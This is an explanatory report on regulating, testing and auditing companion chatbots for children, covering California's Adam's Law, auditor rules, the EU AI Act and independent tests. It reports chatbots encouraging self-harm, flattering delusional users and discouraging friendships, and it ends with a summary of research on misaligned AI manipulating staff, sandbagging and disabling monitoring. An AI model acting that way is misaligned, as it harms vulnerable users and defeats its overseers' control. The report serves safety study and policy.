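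An operator might avoid the risk assessment by treating every user as a child. The clause that allows this approach requires the operator to apply the law's rules on design, crisis response and data to all users, but does not mention the assessment. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), also limits most duties to operators that allow children "once age has been determined". An operator that never determines anyone's age could argue that it is not required to do an assessment. A court might well reject that argument, since such an operator clearly allows children.

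### What the risk assessment must contain

The assessment deals with four "covered harms" that a child might suffer from using the chatbot. The examples in the table do not come from the statute.

| Covered harm | Possible example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or financial | A child injures himself after the chatbot encourages it | Reasonably foreseeable |
| Psychological or emotional | A girl stops seeing her friends and refuses to go to school | Severe, reasonably foreseeable, and harm to "a reasonable child" |
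| Intrusion on privacy | The chatbot coaxes out a boy's secrets and passes them to an advertiser | Highly offensive, and a breach of privacy rights that already exist |
| Discrimination | The chatbot offers worse crisis support to children of one ethnic group | Already illegal |

The "reasonable child" condition could exclude the children most at risk. A reply that would not seriously distress a typical 15-year-old may still reinforce a delusion in one who is developing psychosis. An operator could claim that a reasonable child would not have reacted that way. The condition does not apply to physical harm, so the assessment still has to cover self-harm by unusually vulnerable children. For psychological harm, a careful operator would test vulnerable personas anyway, because its crisis protocol has to work for vulnerable children.

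The operator must summarise its evaluation results for each harm and describe its methods. It must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, describe any tests of its own, and name any child-safety experts who helped design them. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no other tests. This rule is sensible because developers can train on public prompts and a public benchmark may not resemble the product. But the operator writes the justification itself, and the law does not define a good one.

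An earlier version of California's SB 1119 was more specific about the evidence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), covers the bill as it stood on 25 June. The Assembly then amended the bill on 17 and 28 August (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

| Subject | June version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of risk assessment | Every year | Before each new or substantially modified release |
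| Evidence for it | Likelihood of harm, differences between age groups, known vulnerabilities, data from actual use | Results for each harm, methods, and the benchmarks and research consulted |
| Independent audit | Every year | Every two years, with extra audits for some riskier updates |
| Access for researchers | Anonymised audit data | None |
| Flattery | "Excessively sycophantic" replies, with a definition based on engagement and loss of autonomy | "Excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context |

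Requiring an assessment for each release instead of once a year was an improvement, since a yearly assessment could miss an update like the one OpenAI withdrew from GPT-4o. But dropping the list of evidence weakened the requirement, because an operator can now satisfy the wording without reporting separate results for 12-year-olds and 17-year-olds, although any serious assessment would include them.

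Operators may use a single assessment for a "comparable set" of chatbots, but the statute does not define "comparable". Sharing an assessment saves work when two apps differ only in colour scheme. It is riskier when they use the same model with different personalities, because a persona can reverse a model's reply, as Grok's declaration of love to Lee showed.

### The conduct an operator must try to prevent

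Adam's Law also lists 14 kinds of chatbot conduct towards children that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent. Some are familiar from ordinary content tests, including sexual material and encouragement of self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. These include expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, telling the child to hide their use from parents, presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going, and claiming to understand the child because of a special bond.

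Several of these rules are hard to turn into a grading standard. These invented replies are all borderline:

| Conduct to prevent | Borderline reply | What the standard has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging reliance for emotional support | "You can always talk to me about this." | Whether an open invitation counts if the chatbot also suggests talking to a parent |
| Excessive praise or flattery | "This is a brilliant poem!" | How good the poem is, and how old the poet |
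| Claiming to be sentient or capable of emotion | "I'm so sorry to hear that." | Whether a polite phrase amounts to a claim |
| Attempting to diagnose | "What you describe can be a sign of depression." | Where general information ends and diagnosis begins |

OpenAI's example of a good reply offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud". That reply might fail California's rule if the user were a teenager. A high score on a developer's existing test of emotional reliance would therefore not be enough, so operators should write their own standard for these 14 kinds of conduct and have clinicians who work with children review it.

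Testers should also count unhelpful replies, because a chatbot could avoid most of the list by being curt with every child and so be useless to a bullied 13-year-old who has told nobody else. The law does not prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying, and it requires a clear referral to a crisis service.

The default settings for children affect how long tests should be. A child may use the chatbot for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limits. At one message a minute, a single session could reach 60 turns, but most simulated conversations end within 20 turns. Memory of earlier conversations is off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 or over, but parents can switch it on. An operator that tests only the default settings will not know how the chatbot behaves with memory on.

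If the operator concludes that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It may skip the notice if telling the parent could put the child in serious danger. Frequent false alarms can do harm, because a child whose parents are alerted about a song lyric may stop confiding in anyone. The assessment should cover the accuracy of these notices as well as the chatbot's replies.

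### Tests with children and parents

By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, operators must test their interface with representative samples of children and parents. The test has to show that people can find and use the safety features. A parent might have to turn off memory, or a child find the crisis line.

This is the only testing with human participants that Adam's Law expressly requires, and it covers the interface's buttons and menus. No provision requires operators to test whether children who talk with the chatbot become lonelier or more dependent on it. Such a trial would need parental consent and close supervision, which may be reason enough not to require one from every operator. Still, even a perfect result on the interface test would not show whether the conversations are safe.

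The statute gives no sample size either. If 20 parents try to find the time limit and all succeed, the failure rate among all parents could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A sample of 20 is also too small to represent parents who speak little English, parents who use a screen reader and parents who have never opened the app.

### When an update counts as a substantial modification

A "substantial modification" is a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance. Both the risk assessment and the extra audits depend on this definition.

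The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to apply the law's exemption for minor updates. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so if the law had been in force, the company could have called the update minor in good faith and skipped the assessment that might have revealed the problem.

The wording does not settle whether every new version counts or only one that makes a material difference. If only material changes count, an operator has to measure a change to know whether the law requires an assessment. In practice, it can do this by running a small, fixed set of long conversations on every update, including changes to the system prompt, memory or crisis detector, and starting a full assessment if the results move by more than a set amount. It should compare each update with the last version that had a full assessment, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

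An update needs an independent audit before release only if the operator's own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator that tests thoroughly is therefore more likely to have to pay for an audit and delay its release than one that tests little. If an operator's tests with simulated children showed a decline like the one OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1 Instant, the operator would need an audit, but a rival that had never run such tests could release the same model without one. Prosecutors could discourage operators from avoiding tests by treating a superficial assessment as a violation in itself.

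### Reasonable mitigation or no foreseeable capability

Adam's Law requires the operator to "reasonably mitigate" the risks to children that its assessment identifies, but does not ban a chatbot for posing a risk. A year earlier, California legislators tried a stricter test in AB 1064. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025) describes that bill as prohibiting companion chatbots for children unless they met certain conditions, mainly that they not be "foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or violence, or having sexually explicit conversations with a child.

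Newsom vetoed AB 1064. He called the interactions it targeted abhorrent but feared the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on children using these products. He promised to work on a new bill. Padilla's office says the output rules in Adam's Law build on AB 1064.

AB 1064 would have required a tester to show that the chatbot could not foreseeably do any of the listed things, which is a claim about capability. Adam's Law requires the tester to show what the risks are, what the operator did about them and whether those measures worked, which is mostly a claim about propensity before and after the safeguards.

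Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one conversation in 100,000 (the figures here are invented). Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If children hold two million conversations with the chatbot each week, it will encourage self-harm in about 20 of them. Under AB 1064, the first of those conversations would be strong evidence that the chatbot was capable of the harm, and the operator could only argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Under Adam's Law, a court would ask whether the safeguards were reasonable. The operator would have a decent defence if the safeguards had reduced the rate from one in 1,000 and it had also tested them in long conversations.

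Newsom's fear was justified if "capable" is read strictly. No developer can currently prove that a general language model will never produce a given kind of reply, so the law would have kept children from using nearly all such models. Supporters of AB 1064 could answer that "foreseeably" would have softened the test, and that a product that sometimes encourages children to hurt themselves should stay off the market until somebody fixes it.

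The reasonableness test has its own weakness, because courts often judge what is reasonable partly by industry practice. If every operator tests with single prompts, doing so may look reasonable. An operator that wants a firmer defence could record, before testing, the failure rate it considers acceptable for each harm and why further safeguards would do more harm than good.

### Audits and penalties

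The first independent audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before the first public release for chatbots that launch after that date. A chatbot that launches in August 2027 can therefore run for about 17 months without one. Further audits follow every two years. Until 2032, the audit rules do not apply to operators with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year. Many specialist companion apps are probably below that threshold, though they must still complete the risk assessment.

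An auditor must report whether the operator set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and must document the tests of the operator's safeguards. Separate provisions cover who may audit, but none requires the auditor to have new conversations with the chatbot. An operator could pass the audit with well-kept records of weak tests, unless the auditor decides that weak tests breach the duty to mitigate risk.

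The public will see little of the evidence. Operators must publish a child safety policy and a high-level summary of each audit. They must also send a longer summary to the Attorney General, who can request the full audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. Operators do not have to publish the risk assessment or its scores, so parents choosing between two chatbots will not be able to compare the two on risk.

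Public prosecutors can seek penalties for each child a violation affects, with a maximum of $5,000 if the operator was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally. At the lower rate, a single violation affecting 10,000 children could cost an operator $50 million. Families can sue only if a child suffers actual harm, and only over certain duties. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* identifies these duties, which include the crisis protocol and the 14 kinds of conduct but not the risk assessment. If an operator skips the assessment and nobody has yet been harmed, enforcement depends on a prosecutor finding out.

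### Objections from industry and child advocates

Industry groups objected most to vague terms. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that severe psychological harm to "a reasonable child" is nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so widely in development and resilience. The objection has some force, since a reasonable nine-year-old is very different from a reasonable 17-year-old. An operator can address much of the problem by testing personas for each age bracket in the phone signal and reporting the results separately.

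The coalition also called the June definition of sycophancy subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, thought the definition was too vague to obey and possibly violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The final wording drops the term "sycophantic" but still requires someone to decide what counts as excessive praise. The committee's staff doubted that the free-speech argument would succeed, and noted that a Florida judge had rejected a similar defence by Character.AI in a case that later settled.

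TechNet, another trade association, argued that outside audits are expensive, expose confidential information and do not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. That may be true of an audit that only checks paperwork. But OpenAI's internal evaluations missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update, so internal testing is a safe substitute only if someone outside the company can see how good it is.

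TechNet's objection to the time limits was stronger. The limits apply equally to a romantic companion and to an assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork. TechNet argued that fixed limits replace the operator's own risk assessment, which the bill relies on elsewhere. Parents can relax the limits, but only if they link an account.

Legislators met several industry demands. They removed punitive damages, made audits less frequent, exempted smaller companies from audits until 2032, and repealed the older rules for minors that TechNet said would conflict with the new ones.

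The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued that a parallel bill did not go far enough, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*. The institute and Parent Collective asked California to copy parts of a New York bill that builds on the language of AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children. The Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to ban both unpredictable rewards that keep children engaged and training on children's conversations.

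The final law bans romance, claims of a special bond and encouragement of emotional reliance. These bans were not in the committee's summary of the June version. The law does not ban simulated friendship as such. Such a ban would be easier to test than the current rules, since a grader could fail any reply in which the chatbot calls itself a friend, but it would also rule out mild uses, such as a shy child practising small talk.

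The group Oakland Privacy wanted the law to cover all users. Only the older requirements protect adults in California, including a notice that the chatbot is not human and a protocol for suicidal users. One of the people whose deaths appear in the committee's analysis was 23. An operator that correctly identified him as an adult would not have had to include him in its assessment.

### China's thresholds

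China's Interim Measures on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to carry out a safety assessment when they launch a service and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The user thresholds make sense because a harm too rare to show up in a trial can still affect many people once a service grows. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would affect about ten people in a group of 100,000. California's law has no equivalent threshold, so a chatbot could grow from 1,000 child users to a million without a new risk assessment, as long as the operator did not substantially modify it.

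In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment that indicates what such an assessment involves. The assessment would cover the number of users, their ages and how long they spend on the service. It would also describe how the provider recognises users in danger, when human staff take over a conversation and how complaints are handled. Providers would submit their reports to the regulator's provincial office for review.

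Under that draft, officials would see every assessment, whereas a California operator keeps its assessment on file. But government review does not make the tests better. Most items in the draft concern users and procedures, and a provider could describe its takeover procedure in detail without measuring how often the chatbot fails to recognize a user who needs it. Officials who review the assessments would also learn how people use intimate services, which is a privacy risk.

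### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for manipulation, emotion recognition and general-purpose models. A companion chatbot may come under all three or only one.

Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The technique must appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It also bans exploiting someone's vulnerability because of age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation, where significant harm is likely.

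To show that a chatbot complies, a developer would need evidence about both process and outcome. Neither a count of guilt-laden replies nor a persuasion experiment with £1 at stake provides both. The ban is useful against a companion chatbot that pressures lonely users into debt. But the Act does not class every companion chatbot as high-risk, so a developer can release a text-only one without the formal assessment required for high-risk systems.

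The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not use software that scores call-centre staff's mood from their voices, even if it were perfectly accurate. Most other emotion recognition is high-risk, and its providers will have to manage risks, document their tests, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before sale. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027.

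The Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The high-risk duties will therefore apply to a voice companion that detects sadness in a user's tone, but not to a chatbot that detects it in typed words. This difference may matter little to the user, since a chatbot can exploit sadness it detects in text just as well.

The EU also uses "substantial modification" as a trigger for assessment, but defines it differently from California. A change to a high-risk system counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers can describe future updates in advance so that they don't count, much as the FDA allows for medical devices. This would work better for routine retraining of a voice classifier than for a new personality.

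The developers of the most capable models have further duties, which they can meet by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with loss of control, cyber-attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories agree to assess these risks before release and to use their own criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

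The code mainly addresses influence over large populations or powerful decision-makers. DeepMind's experiments on public policy are close to the testing it requires. A companion that persuades one user to give up her savings falls outside this main focus, unless the same model could do the same to thousands of people. OpenAI has signed the code, so the code still applies to it even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework.

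### No pass mark, test length or sample size

Adam's Law and the EU's rules don't set a passing score, a minimum number of turns or a required number of test conversations, and China's draft didn't either. An operator could run 100 single-turn prompts for each harm, see no failures and report a clean result, even though the true failure rate could be as high as 3%.

Legislators have good reasons to leave specific numbers out of testing laws. A test suitable for a homework assistant would be too weak for a romantic companion, and a number in a statute is hard to change. If California had written a 20-turn test into Adam's Law, an operator would have little reason to test conversations of 60 turns, even though a child can reach 60 in one permitted session.

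The EU Act has a partial solution in its rules for high-risk systems. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Providers still choose the threshold, but they break the rule if they lower it after seeing a bad result. California could add the same requirement to the risk assessment without setting a specific threshold, and could ask operators to justify the length and size of their tests in the same document.

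## Outside testers and auditors

Because these laws let operators choose their own tests, the public depends on outsiders to find out whether the tests are any good. Outsiders can test the public product from an ordinary account, test a model with the developer's help, or audit the developer's records. A good result from one of these checks is weak evidence about the others.

| Work | Access | What it can find | What it usually misses |
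|---|---|---|---|
| Test from an ordinary account | The product any customer gets | Harmful replies, weak age checks, features that bypass safeguards | Causes, rare failures, anything before launch |
| Test with the developer's cooperation | A model with some safeguards off, or an unreleased version | Faults in the model, early enough to fix if testing precedes release | Faults in parts the developer did not provide |
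| Audit | Records, staff and internal systems | Whether the company followed its own process and the law | Harm that the process never looked for |

### Common Sense Media's teenage test accounts

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, social media and other products for parents, published tests of the companion apps Character.AI, Replika and Nomi in April 2025. It worked with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation on the tests.

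Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes tests of Character.AI, the only one of the three apps that admitted teenagers. Testers opened accounts modelled on teenagers and adults, then tried to draw out several types of harm, including self-harm, sexual misconduct, manipulation and control. The app refused many of the teenage accounts' prompts, but when testers switched to voice, some had conversations that seemed to have no teenage safeguards. Testing the model through an API would probably have missed this, because the fault lay in the product's voice feature.

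The companions also discouraged human relationships. Duffy reports in *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn't use AI companion apps* that when a tester told Replika their friends thought they talked to it too much, it advised them not to let other people decide how much they talked. A Nomi companion called being with someone else a betrayal. Such examples show that a product can give a harmful reply, but they don't show how often it does. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) concluded that nobody under 18 should use these apps.

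Replika did not respond to Duffy's questions. Nomi's chief executive agreed that children should not use the app and said its terms already banned them. Character.AI said it had declined to fill in a form asking for "a large amount of proprietary information". It also hoped the testers had spoken to real teenage users, which was a fair point because an adult playing a 14-year-old may push a chatbot in ways that few 14-year-olds would. In November 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. Robb mentions lawsuits over teenagers' suicides as background to that change, so it is unclear how much the tests contributed.

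ParentsTogether Action (2025) reached similar findings about Character.AI. It used child accounts and logged 173 instances of emotional manipulation and addiction. Some bots claimed to be human, and others said they felt abandoned while the child was away.

In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told the US Senate that only about one in five test conversations with Meta AI led to appropriate crisis help, even when the prompts clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm. Torney, who ran Common Sense Media's AI programmes, gave no sample size with that figure. If the rate came from four successes in 20 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%.

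Even 44% would be far below the 95% minimum that Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* now sets for detecting clear crisis disclosures. A small test can therefore show that a product fails, but showing that it passes requires a larger one. The product would have to detect 59 disclosures in a row for a tester to be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 95%.

Common Sense Media gave Meta its findings two business days before publishing them. According to Torney, only Meta's crisis communications team got in touch, whereas other companies usually send their safety staff. Meta later said it had fixed the problems, but testers were still getting harmful replies on 12 September 2025. This account comes from a group that was petitioning Meta to switch off companions for under-18s, though the Washington Post independently corroborated many of the test results.

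Two business days is too short for even a willing company to reproduce and repair a fault. But longer notice would leave children exposed to a fault the testers already knew about, so testers could give more time if the company switches off the dangerous feature at once.

In a later assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, Common Sense Media credited the companies with work on suicide prevention but found that the chatbots missed signs of eating disorders, mania, psychosis and other conditions. Companies may have concentrated on the failure that journalists and courts were watching. A retest should therefore repeat the conversations that failed before and add new prompts and tests for related conditions.

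### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published results on 27 August. Each used the other's API, with some of the safeguards outside the model switched off. OpenAI tested Claude on conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, invented facts and scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal the developer did not intend. Of the two reports, only Anthropic's, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025), covered sycophancy.

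Anthropic used simulated users to test GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In the worst cases, the simulated user seemed to have psychosis or mania. The model often questioned the delusion at first and suggested getting help, then became encouraging after the user had ignored the advice for several turns.

Anthropic reported the problem in its own Opus 4 as well as in OpenAI's models, which makes the finding more credible. Competitors also know which faults to look for, because they have made many of the same mistakes. But each gains from the other's bad results, and each may also soften its report to avoid a harsh one in return.

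In their exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already available, including GPT-4o, which had been in service for more than a year. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, after the tests but before their publication. The August version of GPT-5 Instant later did badly on OpenAI's own mental-health tests. If Anthropic had received GPT-5 in July, OpenAI might have learned of the problem in time to fix it.

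Because Anthropic used the API, it also did not test ChatGPT's memory, system prompt or rerouting. A better exchange would cover the finished product as well as the model alone.

### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, and Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September, the day before he signed Adam's Law. AB 1405 requires auditors to register, and SB 813 offers them an optional status with stricter requirements. The rules are too new for anyone to have completed an audit under them.

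According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only auditors registered with the state's Government Operations Agency may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This probably includes the child-safety audits under Adam's Law, the first of which are due by the same date. An operator that finishes its first audit in 2028 could apparently use an unregistered auditor, as long as the auditor meets the requirements in Adam's Law.

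Newsom brought some deadlines forward in an executive order on 18 September. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for opening the register, so the date needs checking against the order. The summary still gives 2029 as the year registration becomes compulsory.

AB 1405 bars an auditor from having any interest or relationship likely to impair its independence, and from evaluating a system it helped to design or run. The auditor may not assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

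An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors, for 12 months after an audit, from taking a job with the company they had audited. Dropping that bar weakened the law, because an auditor who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor's report must cover:

- the scope, the results and the documents that support them
- possible remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate
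- whether the company followed its own safety standards
- anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in evidence or access

The last item could be the most useful, because it requires the auditor to record when an operator provides scores but withholds the conversations behind them. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, and the state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules.

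Suppose a companion app's policy requires a 60-turn crisis test before every release, and the operator makes 12 releases in two years. An auditor who compared release dates with test records might find that the operator skipped the test for three releases and ran it only after launch for a fourth. Nobody with an ordinary account could discover this. But if the policy didn't cover delusions, the auditor could find full compliance and still know nothing about how the app treats a user with psychosis.

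SB 813 might fill some of that gap. Under GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state can designate auditors as "independent verification organizations" if they show expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing ways to measure them. Companies do not have to hire one, but they have a legal incentive to, because an audit that meets the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the company, since a family could ask why it launched the system after an auditor had warned about emotional reliance.

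Industry groups thought AB 1405 came too early. The Business Software Alliance warned that AI auditing was still developing and audits were costly, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce saw no objective standards for judging auditors. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses depend on.

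The comparison with accounting is weak for emotional hazards because accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, while clinicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is good. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Still, mature standards could take years, and auditors may develop them faster by doing audits and disclosing their methods.

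### The access an adequate audit needs

To judge a chatbot's conversations as well as its paperwork, an auditor needs five things, and neither California law guarantees all of them:

- The version due for release, with its system prompt, personas, memory and crisis safeguards.
- Enough use of it to repeat long conversations, both on new accounts and on accounts with a history.
- The raw results of the developer's tests, including failures and runs it left out of its report.
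- Logs of complaints, crisis alerts and staff interventions from earlier versions.
- Time to report a fault, and for the developer to fix it and run the tests again, before launch.

Raw results matter because a developer can repeat a test until it gets a good score. A chatbot that handles 90% of conversations properly has about a 21% chance of scoring at least 93 on a test of 100 conversations. If the developer runs the test five times and reports the best score, the chance rises to 68%. An auditor who sees only the final score cannot tell whether it came from a single run or was the best of five.

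Published schemes of audit levels help describe how far an auditor can rely on the company's word. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

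An auditor could test one release of a companion chatbot in a time-limited audit, but reviewing incident logs and frequent updates requires a longer relationship with the company. The highest level is probably excessive for most companion apps. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusions, so a company could reach a high level in an audit that never examined emotional reliance. Any published level should come with a list of the hazards the auditor tested for.

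### Who pays, and who chooses the auditor

SB 813 lets a designated auditor accept payment from the company at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the result. AB 1405 likewise does not treat reasonable pay as a conflict of interest in itself. But the company can choose its auditor, and an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment with factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a solution. Researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Pollution is easier to recheck than a chatbot's effect on a user, but California could try the same approach by charging operators a fee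 and assigning auditors from its register.

Free access can also make auditors dependent on the companies they audit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 of free credits for the work, and that METR used a model from the same family as those in the attack. Few non-profits could afford that much. A fund that buys credits for auditors would let them criticise a company without risking their access.

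Common Sense Media has a similar problem. On 5 May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products, with funding from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and others. Common Sense Media (2026) says that the institute has full control over what it publishes and keeps current employees of its funders off its advisory board. In January, Common Sense Media had also joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure that would require independent safety audits (Common Sense Media, 2026).

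According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". It had already published critical assessments of both companies' chatbots before announcing the institute, so these ratings do not show whether industry funding affects its judgement. A tester without industry funding could repeat some of its tests and compare the results.

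### People with clinical and technical skill

An auditor of a companion chatbot has to understand how memory changes a model's replies and how a person with mania talks. Few people are trained in both. Under AB 1405, the members of an audit team can have the necessary skills between them, which is more realistic than expecting one person to have them all.

SB 813's criteria for designated auditors mention "sufficient technical expertise", and its working groups must include AI engineers and safety experts, but the bill does not name clinicians. The Government Operations Agency could correct this in its detailed criteria by requiring clinical expertise for audits of products that people use for emotional support.

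Clinicians' time is likely to be the main limit on such audits. If reading and rating a 60-turn conversation takes half an hour, three clinicians each rating the same 200 conversations need 300 hours in total, more than seven weeks of full-time work for one person. A language-model grader could select conversations for them to read, but the clinicians should also read a random sample, or they will never see the failures the grader misses.

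### Privacy and trade secrets

Incident logs contain some of the most private things users write, and users who confided in a chatbot did not agree to let an auditor read their conversations. Developers also worry that rivals could copy their system prompts, or that people could use the details of a crisis detector to evade it.

JCOTS says that companies closely guard data, test reports and product access, so governments and independent researchers have to collect their own evidence, which is slow. Common Sense Media, for example, had to test Character.AI without the information it had requested.

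Auditors can often protect privacy by reading fewer conversations. If a developer mishandled 1% of its crisis alerts, a random sample of 300 alerts has about a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled case. The developer could remove names and keep the sample on its own computers. But the auditor must draw the sample, because a developer that picks the conversations can leave out the mishandled ones.

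SB 813 offers a useful model for handling trade secrets. Designated auditors must report each year on their methods and funding. They may redact secrets, but they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same approach would work for audit reports. An auditor could publish the hazards tested, the number and length of conversations, the failure rates and the gaps in access, while withholding the system prompt and the test prompts.

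### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The essay was about how fast companies develop their most capable models, and neither pledge appears to include tests for emotional reliance, reinforced delusions or suicidal crises.

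According to Mondaq, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order asking for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on designated auditors inside the leading AI companies, a verified "kill switch", and reports of incidents in which people lose control of a model. He also asked about independent checks of the companies' risk assessments, and the state could choose to include harm to users.

Embedded evaluators could be very useful for these hazards because they would see small updates as well as major releases. In April 2025, they could have asked OpenAI's testers why the new GPT-4o felt slightly off. But working beside the same colleagues every day could make them reluctant to block a launch, so the companies should rotate them and let them report directly to a regulator.

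Evaluators testing a model at OpenAI or Anthropic would not see what a start-up does with it after giving it a romantic persona and a year of memories. The start-up would need its own auditor, though Adam's Law exempts smaller companies from audits until 2032.

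## A safety case for manipulation, worked through for a companion chatbot

An auditor can do more for a small company's companion chatbot if the developer has first written a safety case, which explains why it believes the product is safe. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for a safety case about manipulation. It focuses on AI systems that companies use internally, in a scenario where a system has picked up a goal its developer never intended and manipulates employees to pursue it, for example by blackmailing an engineer or persuading a researcher to switch off monitoring.

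The paper's example of a top claim is that the system will not copy itself to an outside computer, with a risk limit of one in a million per year. A developer can argue for such a claim in three ways: the system can't manipulate people well enough (inability), safeguards would stop it (control), or it wouldn't try (trustworthiness).

### The evidence for inability, control and trustworthiness

For an inability argument, Dassanayake and colleagues want experiments in which the system tries to manipulate people and fails. Testers would use a version without the usual safeguards, or train it to manipulate, so that a failure shows a lack of skill rather than a refusal. Their example pass mark is 99% confidence that the system succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Reaching that confidence takes about 4,600 attempts per task, even if the system never succeeds.

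A developer can also argue indirectly that the system lacks an ability that manipulation requires, such as understanding its own situation, planning ahead or working out what other people think and feel. This argument is weaker because the developer may have overlooked a way to manipulate people without that ability. Testers also have to rule out sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. One way to check is to add random noise to the model's internal numbers. A model that lacks the skill should get steadily worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging.

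In a control argument, the developer assumes the system can manipulate people and will try. The developer's safeguards may detect manipulative conversations, disrupt them, or make people harder to manipulate. A red team trains a stand-in model to manipulate, then tests the safeguards on volunteers or on other AI models. The results carry over to real use only if the stand-in is at least as skilled as the real system and the test subjects are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible employee.

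For a trustworthiness argument, testers set up honeypots, realistic situations where the system has an opportunity and a reason to manipulate someone. Training records may also show that manipulative behaviour became rarer as training penalised it. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this evidence too weak to support a safety case for a highly capable model.

### From employees to customers

A companion chatbot can harm people even if it has no hidden goal and nobody intends the harm. A user may stop phoning her sister because the app is warm, always available and remembers everything she tells it, all qualities the developer designed it to have. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained on user feedback learned to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users, who rated it highly, while behaving properly with everyone else.

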